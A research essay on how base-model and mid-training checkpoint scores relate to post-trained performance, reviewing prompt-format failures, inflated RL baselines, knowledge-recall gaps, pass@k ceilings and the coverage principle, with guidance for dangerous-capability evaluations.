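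The second criterion, agreement between base and instruct rankings, is more relevant to a correction. With better prompting, the average τ on six Llama models of very different sizes rose from 0.41 to 0.78, which means the share of pairs in the same order rose from about 71% to 89%. When Luan and colleagues gave 16 of their own checkpoints identical supervised fine-tuning, τ rose only from 0.07 to 0.26, or from 54% of pairs to 63%. The second result matters more for a mid-run estimate because it compares similar checkpoints from the same developer. Even with better prompting, the base score only weakly indicated which checkpoint would be better after fine-tuning.

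### Reinforcement-learning gains over a low baseline

The same errors have inflated published estimates of the gap. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the pre-RL scores reported in seven widely read RL papers with Qwen's official figures and with the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting score was far too low. In several cases, the model after RL scored below the properly measured model before RL. Likely causes included answer formats and parsers, sampling temperature, token limits and missing examples.

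*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported that RL with correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, from a baseline of 49.4% (Shao and colleagues). Rewarding outputs at random added 21.4 points, and rewarding only the presence of a boxed answer added 13.8. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.3%. Against that baseline, RL with correct answers would have raised the score by 14.2 points and random rewards by 6.5, while rewarding boxed answers would have lowered it by 1.1.

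A reader of the essay objected that a better test procedure might raise the scores after RL just as much, leaving the gains unchanged. Chandak and colleagues, who had only compared published numbers, replied that they could not rerun the tests because, to their knowledge, the papers' trained weights were not public. The objection is reasonable, but two other results suggest that the procedure affects scores much more before RL than after it.

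Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RL using the R1 template, Qwen's own template and no template. The model's average scores before training were 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1% respectively. Given suitable training questions, all three versions ended near 40%, so the apparent gain from RL was about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the template. They conclude that an unsuitable template destroys ability that RL then has to rebuild.

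The other is the standardised comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who tested base and RL models with the same software. Three RL versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the base model. So a real gain remained, but it was about half the 29 points in *Spurious Rewards*. The table lists the scores for this one set of base weights.

| Procedure | MATH-500 score | Source |
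|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Standardised test | 64.3% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Latin filler | 68.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| Question alone | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| One selected worked example | 75.4% | Wang and colleagues |

After RL on that selected example, Wang and colleagues' model scored 79.2%, only 4 points more than with the example in its prompt. On average over six benchmarks, putting the example in the prompt recovered 15.0 of the 17.8 points that RL added to the 7B model. For the 1.5B model it recovered 7.9 of 17.4, so the share of a gap due to measurement error can differ even between two sizes of model in the same family.

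Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with a reward for any answer the parser could read, right or wrong. This raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.0%, while a reward for correct answers raised it to 73.6%. Most of the gain from rewarding correct answers therefore needed no information about which answers were correct. Qwen2.5 may be an extreme case, partly because its pretraining data may have included material like these tests. Shao and colleagues found that uninformative rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. But Llama's base models scored low under an instruction prompt in the BOSE experiments, which shows that badly measured baselines are not confined to Qwen.

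A correction can be wrong if the gap and the new checkpoint are measured with different prompting procedures. If an analyst estimates a gap of 29 points from baselines like the 49.4% and adds it to a new checkpoint's score from a good prompt, they will overestimate the finished model's score by about 15 points.

### A procedure for scoring a checkpoint

1. **Try a fixed list of formats.** For multiple choice, use letter scoring, full-answer scoring and written answers. For written answers, try the question alone, a plain "Problem:" and "Solution:" layout, and the developer's chat template. Run each of them with no examples and with about four, using at least two different sets of examples. Agents need their own formats, because the form of the transcript affects their scores as well.

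2. **Remove mechanical failures.** Match the stopping rule to the prompt, and raise the token limit until few answers are cut off. Compare the parser with a second one or with a language model as judge, and read a sample of the outputs on which they disagree.

3. **Choose the format on separate questions.** Picking the highest score on the test itself favours lucky formats. At a true score of 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points on 500 questions and 9.1 on 30. If five formats are equally good and their errors are independent, the best will appear about 2.6 points too high on the larger test and 10.6 on the smaller. Real errors are partly shared, since every format uses the same questions, so the bias will be smaller, but a separate set avoids it. The tuned models need an equally careful search, or the error will simply move from *b* to *p*.

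4. **Keep the format for the whole run.** A switch from full-answer to letter scoring halfway through can look like a jump in ability. If earlier checkpoints with tuned versions exist, prefer the format whose base scores best predict the tuned ones, even if another gives higher scores.

5. **Report the spread.** Give the score in the chosen format and the range over all the formats. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten random seeds for small benchmarks, with the mean and standard deviation. They found that temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points, and different hardware by up to 8 on a 30-question test. The report should also include the prompts, sampling settings, token limit and software versions.

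6. **Look for signs of a format failure.** Suspect one if the model picks the same letter for almost every question, if the parser finds no answer in many outputs, or if many outputs reach the token limit or start a new question. Other signs are a lenient score far above the strict one, a large improvement from a single example, and scores that jump between neighbouring checkpoints while bits per byte on correct answers improves smoothly.

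A format failure can still produce readable outputs, as the Latin filler showed, so the analyst needs to compare formats even when the parser works. If the signs of format failure persist in every format, the analyst should treat the score as a lower bound on the model's capability and leave it out of the fit.

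## How much post-training changes scores on knowledge tests

When the base score comes from a suitable format, the remaining gap depends mainly on the task and is smallest for recalling facts. On multiple-choice knowledge tests, post-training has typically added zero to six points for base models that already scored above chance. When the model has to produce the fact itself, post-training has more often lowered scores by a few points.

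### Multiple-choice tests and exams

Early instruction tuning brought modest gains on MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.4% as a base model in 2023 and 68.9% after brief fine-tuning on instructions, with five worked examples in the prompt both times. Similar tuning raised Google's PaLM-62B from 55.1% to 59.6%, and a version with more pretraining from 62.8% to 66.1%. Meta's OPT-30B gained much more, from 26.1% to 43.2%, but its base score was about the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

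OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed by up to about 13 points, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Much of that change could be chance, because a score of 74% on a 60-question exam has a standard error of almost 6 points. By contrast, post-training raised GPT-4's score on METR's agent tasks by 26 points, so a constant correction fitted to the exams would have missed nearly all of that gain.

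More recent pairs show the same contrast between knowledge and other tasks. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing language models, compares four small base models with their instruction-tuned releases. All the models ran on the same software, with no examples for MMLU and five for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

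| Model | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | 41% | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| Minitron-4B | 56% | 57% | 25% | 31% |
| Gemma3-4B | 58% | 58% | 38% | 76% |
| Gemma3-1B | 24% | 39% | 3% | 25% |

The three models that started well above chance gained at most 2 points on MMLU. They gained 6 to 38 points on GSM8K, and Gemma3-4B doubled its score there but gained nothing on MMLU. He and colleagues suggest that developers put a lot of mathematics and code into their instruction data, and that reinforcement learning improves multi-step reasoning further.

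Gemma3-1B's 15-point gain on MMLU looks like an exception, but its base score was at chance, as OPT's was. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With four options its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75

By this formula, Gemma3-1B's knowledge of the answers was 0% before tuning and 19% after it. Instruction tuning is unlikely to have added that much knowledge on a test that covers 57 subjects. More likely, the base model could not yet connect the letters with the options. Another result from He and colleagues supports this explanation: the same base model scored 72% on ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions that the software marks by full-answer scoring. ARC-Easy is easier than MMLU, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the MMLU material the base model had learned, but a model that can answer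 so many elementary science questions should score above chance on MMLU.

An analyst should therefore not average the gains of OPT-30B and Gemma3-1B with the others, because they mostly measure a format failure.

The recent gains are also smaller than LLaMA's 5.5 points, possibly because modern base scores already include a gain from instruction data in late pretraining, as in the Index SLM run. The older gap may be a better estimate for a checkpoint from before that data was added, but four small models are too few to be sure.

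### Recalling a fact without options

A multiple-choice test includes the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Short-answer tests measure recall more directly, but they depend more on how the model phrases its answers. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models on 2,000 questions they had checked by hand. The answer to each question is one fact from Wikipedia, such as the city and state where someone was born.

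The answers were scored in two ways. *Exact match* requires the model's output to be the reference answer or an accepted alias, with nothing else. *Contains* requires only that the reference answer appear somewhere in the output. The choice of score can change which model does better, as it does for LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model tuned from LLaMA-7B.

| Examples in the prompt | Scoring | LLaMA-7B (base) | Vicuna-7B (tuned) | Gap |
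|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact match | 14.7% | 24.7% | +10.0 |
| None | Contains | 35.2% | 33.3% | −2.0 |
| Ten | Exact match | 35.1% | 31.0% | −4.1 |
| Ten | Contains | 36.8% | 34.7% | −2.1 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base model often gave the right answer inside a longer text, which exact-match scoring counted as wrong. Ten examples were enough to teach it the expected format, and the apparent 10-point gain from post-training then became a loss.

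With ten examples, the tuned model had a lower exact-match score than its base model in ten of the eleven pairs in the results. The losses ranged from 2 points for Falcon-40B to 14 for Mistral-7B. The exception was UL2, which gained 0.4 points. The median loss across the eleven pairs was about 4 points by exact match but only 2 by the contains score, so perhaps half of the typical loss came from how the tuned models phrased their answers. The contains score is biased toward longer answers, which have more chances to include the right words.

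These models date from 2023 or earlier, and outside groups had tuned some of them on fairly small datasets. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) found a larger loss in some newer models. They had entered a contest in which a model of at most 32 billion parameters has to list every correct answer for a subject and a relation, such as all the countries that border a given country. The rules forbid fine-tuning and looking anything up. For nearly a fifth of the questions, the correct response is an empty list, as with a question about where a living person died.

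Khalil and Mourad's best system gave the base version of Gemma-3-27B text to complete instead of questions. For the area of a lake, the prompt listed the areas of five other places in identically worded sentences and ended with "The total area of Vygozero is". The system sampled 64 completions, grouped numbers within 5% of each other, and returned the median of the largest group. For relations with several possible answers, it took up to 256 samples and kept the answers that recurred often enough. Khalil and Mourad compared it with a separate system they had built around the tuned version's chat interface. This second system had its own examples and a step for verifying candidate answers.

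The contest scores each response by F1, which is 2T/(S + G), where S is the number of answers the model lists, G is the number in the reference list, and T is the number that match. A correct empty list scores 1.

| Relation | Base model, completion | Tuned model, chat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.820 | 0.617 | −0.203 |
| Seating capacity | 0.316 | 0.160 | −0.156 |
| City of death | 0.570 | 0.480 | −0.090 |
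| Stock exchange | 0.872 | 0.784 | −0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.338 | 0.271 | −0.067 |
| Land borders | 0.958 | 0.946 | −0.012 |
| All questions | 0.684 | 0.568 | −0.116 |

The base model scored higher on every relation. Its lead was largest on exact numbers and almost zero on land borders, where both versions were nearly perfect. But the two systems differed in more than their weights, so the total lead of 0.116 overstates the effect of tuning.

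To isolate the effect of the weights, Khalil and Mourad ran their completion system on the base and tuned versions of four models. The tuned weights lowered the score by 0.085 for both Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-12B, by 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and by 0.000 for Gemma-2-27B. A smaller test on 100 questions about areas suggests that giving chat models a completion prompt was not the main cause of these drops. The tuned Gemma-3-27B's most frequent answer was right on 59% of those questions in chat and 58% with the completion prompt, compared with 88% for the base model.

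Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-27B come from the same company and are the same size, but one lost nothing in post-training and the other lost 0.085. A correction for recall therefore can't depend on model size alone, and a developer that changes its post-training recipe between generations may have to measure the gap again.

### Lost facts and hidden facts

A lower recall score after tuning could mean that training has overwritten some facts, or that the model is now less likely to state them. The distinction matters if someone else could obtain the weights, because further training or a better prompt may recover facts that the model still stores but does not state.

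Khalil and Mourad argue that the tuned Gemma 3 models have forgotten facts. Their evidence is the share of questions with the right answer in at least one sampled response. On the questions about areas, this share fell from 95% to 69% for Gemma-3-27B and from 84% to 47% for Gemma-3-12B. It fell by 5 points for Gemma-2-27B and 3 for Mistral-Nemo, both within the error of a 100-question test.

This evidence shows that the right answers became rarer, but it can't show that they are gone. If a model gives the right answer with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which is 97% for *q* = 0.3 and 18% for *q* = 0.02. Tuning that reduced *q* from 0.3 to 0.02 would remove most such answers from a sample of ten, even though the model would still give them far more often than if it were guessing areas at random. A short fine-tuning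 run on the areas of other lakes would be more informative. If it brought the missing answers back, the weights must have contained them all along.

Yuan and colleagues showed that a prompt can stop a model from stating many facts it could otherwise give, without any change to its weights. With ten correct examples in the prompt, the base LLaMA-65B scored 52.5% by exact match. They then replaced the answers in the examples with wrong ones of the same type, such as the wrong branch of the military for a soldier. The score fell by more than two-fifths, to 29.5%, probably because the model continued the pattern of plausible but false answers.

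Fine-tuning might create a similar but more lasting pattern. When example responses contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, it learns to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the answer. Yuan and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on different sets of facts. Training on facts the model had already learned gave better recall than training on unknown facts or a mixture of the two. This supports the view that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and instruction tuning mainly changes how the model expresses it.

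Whether and how a model answers can change much more. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven instruction-tuned models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data mixed with general data. The results therefore show the effect of an additional training stage, not the full gap from a base model. The paper reports each change as a percentage of the model's score before this training.

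After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% for the LLaMA models and 11.3% for the Gemma models, while the Qwen models stayed stable. Most of the drop was in mathematics and code. The length and detail of answers fell by 36% for LLaMA and 39% for Gemma. The models also refused incomplete prompts more often, and Gemma's attempt rate on them fell by 55%. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, changed the models much less and partly reversed the effects of fine-tuning.

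A model that gives shorter answers and declines more often will lose points on many knowledge tests even if its stored facts are intact. Evaluators can check for this by reporting refusals and empty answers separately from wrong ones. They should also test in several languages, because an English-only test can miss large changes. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, gained 0.4% on the English-language MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while its multilingual robustness scores fell by 16.4%.

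Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) post-trained checkpoints taken during pretraining, which makes their paper, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, the closest evidence to a mid-run estimate. They trained each checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems until its performance stopped improving. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning (RL) on the same problems left those scores essentially unchanged. One plausible reason is that RL trains on text the model generates, so it changes the model's behavior less. A finished assistant is trained on a much broader mixture of data than mathematics, so its scores may fall less. But the result shows that the gap on general tests can depend on the training method even when the checkpoint and the problems are the same.

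### Knowledge tests that also require reasoning

Some tests that are considered knowledge tests behave more like mathematics tests. Many GPQA questions, for example, require the model to combine several facts or carry out a calculation. Suppose a question requires two facts, each of which the model recalls with probability *r*, and then reasoning that it gets right with probability *q*. If these steps are independent and the model never guesses, it answers correctly with probability r²q.

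Suppose a base model that answers immediately has recall *r* = 0.80 and *q* = 0.40, so it scores 26%. Post-training lowers *r* to 0.77 but teaches the model to reason before answering, which raises *q* to 0.90. The model now scores 53%. The gap is −3 points on a test of single facts and +27 points on this one, although both tests depend on the same stored knowledge.

Reasoning seems to add little when a question only tests recall. Khalil and Mourad tested two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the questions about areas, including one trained to reason at length. Both scored 43%, although the reasoning version used about ten times as much GPU time. A model can't work out the area of a lake from other things it knows, though it could perhaps use them to roughly check its answer.

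Before choosing a correction, an analyst should sort the questions by whether they require recall or reasoning. One way to do this is to compare a tuned model's scores with and without reasoning before the answer. If the scores are close, the gaps measured on recall tests apply. If reasoning raises the scores a lot, the correction should come from tests of reasoning. A single average over both kinds of question would be wrong for each.

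### What a base score supports on hazardous knowledge

Developers often test for dangerous capabilities with questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or computer security. If a question asks only for a fact, a fairly measured base score needs little or no upward correction. In the MMLU pairs that started above chance, tuning added between 0 and 5.5 points. A checkpoint that scores 62% on a four-option test of such facts would therefore probably score between 62% and 68% after tuning, if nothing else changed. This range does not account for facts the model may learn during the rest of pretraining.

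On short-answer questions, the same evidence suggests that the post-trained model will score a little below the base model, but the lower score would be a poor estimate of the danger. A post-trained model may refuse the questions, as gpt-oss did. It may also have learned to answer briefly, to decline when unsure, or to give the right answer in 2% of attempts instead of 30%. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to answer, supply better examples or take many samples. If the base checkpoint leaks, there is no post-training to undo.

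When a model scores lower after post-training, the base score is the better estimate of the knowledge in its weights, and the post-trained score may understate it. The post-trained score still helps predict what ordinary users can get through a chat interface that the developer controls. Safeguards against theft of the weights should be based on the higher score.

A high base score on such a test shows only that the model can recognise or recall the facts in the questions, not that it could plan an experiment or find out why one failed. Those tasks require reasoning and often tools, so the small gap on recall tests doesn't indicate how much post-training will raise performance on them.

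A base score at chance supports even weaker conclusions, because the model may be unable to use the answer letters, as Gemma3-1B apparently was. Until an evaluator has tried other formats, such a score is not evidence that the finished model will lack knowledge of the subject.

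## How much reinforcement learning and repeated sampling change scores on reasoning tasks

On mathematics and coding problems, reinforcement learning can more than double a model's pass@1, a much larger change than post-training usually makes on knowledge tests. But when the models from before and after RL each get hundreds of attempts per problem, most of the gain often disappears, and sometimes the earlier model scores higher. An evaluator can measure pass@k on an unfinished checkpoint without any post-training, but that score is not a reliable upper limit on what the finished model could do in one attempt. Many experiments are consistent with such a limit, but in several the finished model exceeded it.

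### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each problem, but this is noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. A better method makes n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n all failed. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

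Suppose a model tries to repair a date function ten times and succeeds twice. The estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the measured success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ instead gives 49%. This second method is too low on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The first method is right on average as long as the attempts are independent.

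### Gains that shrink with more attempts

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems on a 100-problem test and never solves the other 10, so its pass@1 is 9%. RL then raises the success rate to 90% on 60 of those 90 problems but lowers it to zero on the other 30, so pass@1 rises to 54%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all of the 90, while the RL model solves 60. The RL model scores 45 points higher with one attempt but about 30 points lower with 64, and the base model moves ahead at 11 attempts.

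RL can cause such losses because raising the probability of successful outputs lowers the probability of all others. A correct but rare approach can become even less likely if the model seldom samples it during training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The code and visual experiments started from models that had already had some post-training. The RL models scored higher when k, the number of samples per problem, was small, but the starting models generally scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at k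 = 128.

They also followed one 7B base model through a longer RL run. The table gives its scores on MATH-500 and on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a harder competition set.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
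| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the pass@1 gain came in the first 150 steps, with almost no drop in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by 4. With 256 attempts per problem on MATH-500, the base model scored below the RL-trained model after 150 steps of RL but above it after 300, so the number of attempts the base model needs to overtake the RL-trained model depends on the length of RL training as well as on the test. The 40-point rise in pass@1 on MATH-500 probably overstates the improvement in reasoning, because Yue and colleagues gave the base model no worked examples and it often produced badly formatted answers.

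Average scores also don't show which problems a model gains and loses, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts each. Their main example was ProRL, an unusually long RL run on a 1.5B model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The second version of ProRL gained 48 problems that the starting model never solved and lost 175 that the starting model had solved, while both solved 2,388. Losses exceeded gains for all eight RL models in the study, though for some the difference was tiny. The two 14B models each lost 23 problems, while one gained 8 and the other 16.

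The results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, show that the crossing point can vary widely. ProRL had trained on puzzles from this collection and learned its answer format, so Wu and colleagues adjusted the prompts and parser to keep the starting model from losing credit over formatting.

| Puzzle | Pass@1, before → after RL | Pass@k at the largest k, before → after RL | Smallest tested k at which the starting model led |
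|---|---|---|---|
| Power functions | 47% → 62% | 100% → 90% (k = 1,024) | 16 |
| Family relationships | 14% → 84% | 100% → 88% (k = 1,024) | 128 |
| Leg counting | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (k = 1,024) | 256 |
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (k = 2,048) | None; level at 2,048 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% → 88% | 90% → 100% (k = 4,096) | None |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not always narrow a model in this way. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems, once with RL and once with SFT. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RL version scored 41% and the SFT version 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT version scored 67%, the base model 63% and the RL version 55%. A correction fitted to models trained only with RL may therefore be wrong for a recipe that begins with a lot of SFT, even if the training problems are the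 same.

### Base and instruction-tuned models at 20 attempts

In January 2026, Munjal and colleagues compared base models of 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions at pass@20. The table shows five of their eight pairs. GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples, and prompts for the clinical test MedCalc contained none.

| Model | MATH-500, base → tuned | GSM8K, base → tuned | MedCalc, base → tuned |
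|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-3B | 29.0% → 67.2% | 73.9% → 81.3% | 62.1% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8% → 78.0% | 96.2% → 97.4% | 70.1% → 60.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52.6% → 59.8% | 95.4% → 91.5% | 51.7% → 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8% → 95.2% | 97.1% → 95.8% | 63.0% → 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8% → 94.2% | 97.9% → 95.8% | 76.2% → 70.1% |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuning helps small models a lot, does little for large ones, and transfers poorly to unfamiliar domains such as medicine. But they sampled the tuned and base models differently, which makes the comparison uneven. They ran the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes 20 attempts nearly identical, so the tuned scores are close to pass@1. The base models started each attempt with a different first token, so their attempts varied much more and their scores benefit from having 20 of them. A base lead of a few points in this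 table therefore does not show that tuning damaged the model's reasoning.

LLaMA3-3B's base scores on MedCalc exactly match SmolLM-3B's in six of seven categories. This suggests a copying error, so the LLaMA3-3B result on MedCalc may be unreliable.

Despite these problems, the table shows that the gap can change sign between tests. With the same sampling, LLaMA3-70B gained 7 points on MATH-500 and lost 7 on MedCalc.

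Munjal and colleagues also tested the tuned models on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters competition problems so that the familiar solution no longer works. Kimi-K2 dropped from 94.2% on MATH-500 to 76.3% on the altered problems, and LLaMA3-70B dropped from 59.8% to 22.2%. These drops suggest that high scores on standard problems depend partly on familiar solution patterns. The study includes no base-model scores on the altered problems, so these results are of little use for estimating the gap between base and post-trained models.

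### How longer reasoning adds to the gap

Part of the gap on these tests comes from how much a model writes before it answers. The tuned models in the same study were tested on MedCalc twice with the same weights, once with a direct question and once with an added request to think step by step.

| Tuned model | Direct question | With step-by-step request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 38.0% | 70.1% | +32.1 |
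| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.9% | 65.8% | +24.9 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 21.8% | 44.9% | +23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 56.8% | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.0 |

The request may have made so little difference to the Qwen3 models because they reasoned at length under both prompts. For the other three models, it added 23 to 32 points, more than most of the base-to-tuned gaps in the previous table. An analyst cannot use a correction fitted to scores with reasoning to predict the scores of a system that answers directly.

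RL can teach a model to reason at length without being asked. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B averaged 1,426 tokens per answer across five mathematics benchmarks and scored 43%. After RL with DAPO, it averaged 4,989 tokens and scored 61%. Longer answers don't always explain the gain, though. ProRL raised its starting model's accuracy from 55% to 65% while cutting its answers from 10,422 tokens to 6,479.

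Yang separates these effects by writing pass@1 as a product:

pass@1 = share of attempts that finish × share of finished attempts that are right

A model's score depends on how many attempts it finishes within the token limit and how many of those it gets right. A model that finishes half its attempts and gets 60% of those right scores 30%. If a higher limit lets it finish 95% with the same accuracy, it scores 57% without further training. In Yang's comparison of 20 RL models with their starting models, RL improved both factors, by amounts that depended on the limit. On competition mathematics, when the starting model already finished at least 90% of its attempts, better accuracy added about 8 points and changes in the finishing rate subtracted 1. When it finished fewer, accuracy added about 4 points and finishing added about 5.

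A tight token limit can also hide a gain from RL. After RL, a version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer answers, and the share of them it finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%.

### The coverage principle

A theory of why pass@k might predict the results of post-training comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. It holds that post-training can succeed when the base model already gives good responses enough probability. They define

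Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a problem, π is a distribution of good responses, y is a response drawn from π, and π̂ is the base model. Cov_N is the share of responses drawn from π that are at least N times less likely under the base model than under π. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage.

If π produces a certain proof with probability 0.2 and the base model produces it with probability 0.001, the ratio is 200, so the proof counts as missing at N = 100 but covered at N = 1,000. This definition applies to whole responses, which is stricter than necessary when only the answer matters, because many derivations lead to the same answer. Chen and colleagues note that a weaker condition on answers is enough in that case.

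They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. They cite evidence that RL can also fail without coverage, but say the minimal conditions for it to succeed are unknown.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe one reason why RL would need it. In a common RL method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training signal for attempt i is

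Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every rᵢ equals r̄, so the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time produces at least one success in 57% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure is 0.8%.

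Coverage can also get worse while loss, the usual measure of pretraining progress, keeps falling. Chen and colleagues sometimes saw this in small models they trained on a graph problem. Loss is an average prediction error, so it can fall when common responses become more likely, even if rare correct ones become less likely. For large N, coverage also predicted pass@N better than loss did. A smooth fall in loss is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint's potential after RL is still rising.

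### Whether base pass@k is a ceiling

If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, one could infer from the coverage principle that the post-trained model's pass@1 cannot exceed the base model's pass@k. This stronger claim is useful only for a k that the analyst fixes in advance, such as 256. At k = 1, any successful RL run disproves it. As k grows without limit, base pass@k approaches 100%, because a language model gives every finite text some probability, so the claim no longer rules out any score.

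Given a few hundred attempts, a base model can often solve the problems that its RL-trained version solves. On the AIME 2024 competition, Yue and colleagues' RL model solved 19 of 30 problems, and its base model solved all of those and four more. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B base model got wrong in its single most likely answer and got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though these were not very hard for it, as it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. Yang found that problems the starting model could not solve in eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 points to RL gains. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model solved, 3.5% still met that description after resampling or a reading of the solutions.

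Some of the evidence is weak because it comes from a small test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL lowered Qwen3-14B's pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RL helped the model solve essentially no new problems. The test had 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem.

Where the ceiling holds, it can be far above the pass@1 score a model reaches after RL. For the 7B model on Omni-MATH, base pass@256 was 69.1%, but Yue and colleagues tried six RL methods and reached a pass@1 of at most 28.3%. An analyst who used the ceiling to estimate pass@1 after RL would have overestimated it by more than 40 points.

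The clearest violation is the 20-vertex graph-colouring puzzle. ProRL solved 88% of instances in a single attempt, while its starting model solved 76% with 2,048 attempts and needed 4,096 to reach 90%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could perform the individual steps but rarely got them all right in the same attempt. For example, a solution that takes ten independent steps succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts if each step succeeds half the time, but about 90% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time.

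Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an experiment to observe such combinations. They pretrained a small model on rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two highest difficulty levels in 1,024 attempts, but the RL model reliably solved such problems within 16. It had learned to merge rules. For example, it could combine "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a" to go directly from "bae" to "a". In a similar experiment on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B trained with RL found solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

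These results exceed the ceiling but don't refute the coverage principle. Most of the letter problems in RL training were easy enough to solve one rule at a time, so the model could earn rewards on them, develop shortcuts, and use those shortcuts on harder problems. The base model's samples covered the parts of a solution but almost never a complete one. Chess experiments provide similar evidence, since RL brought out moves that were nearly absent from the base model's samples.

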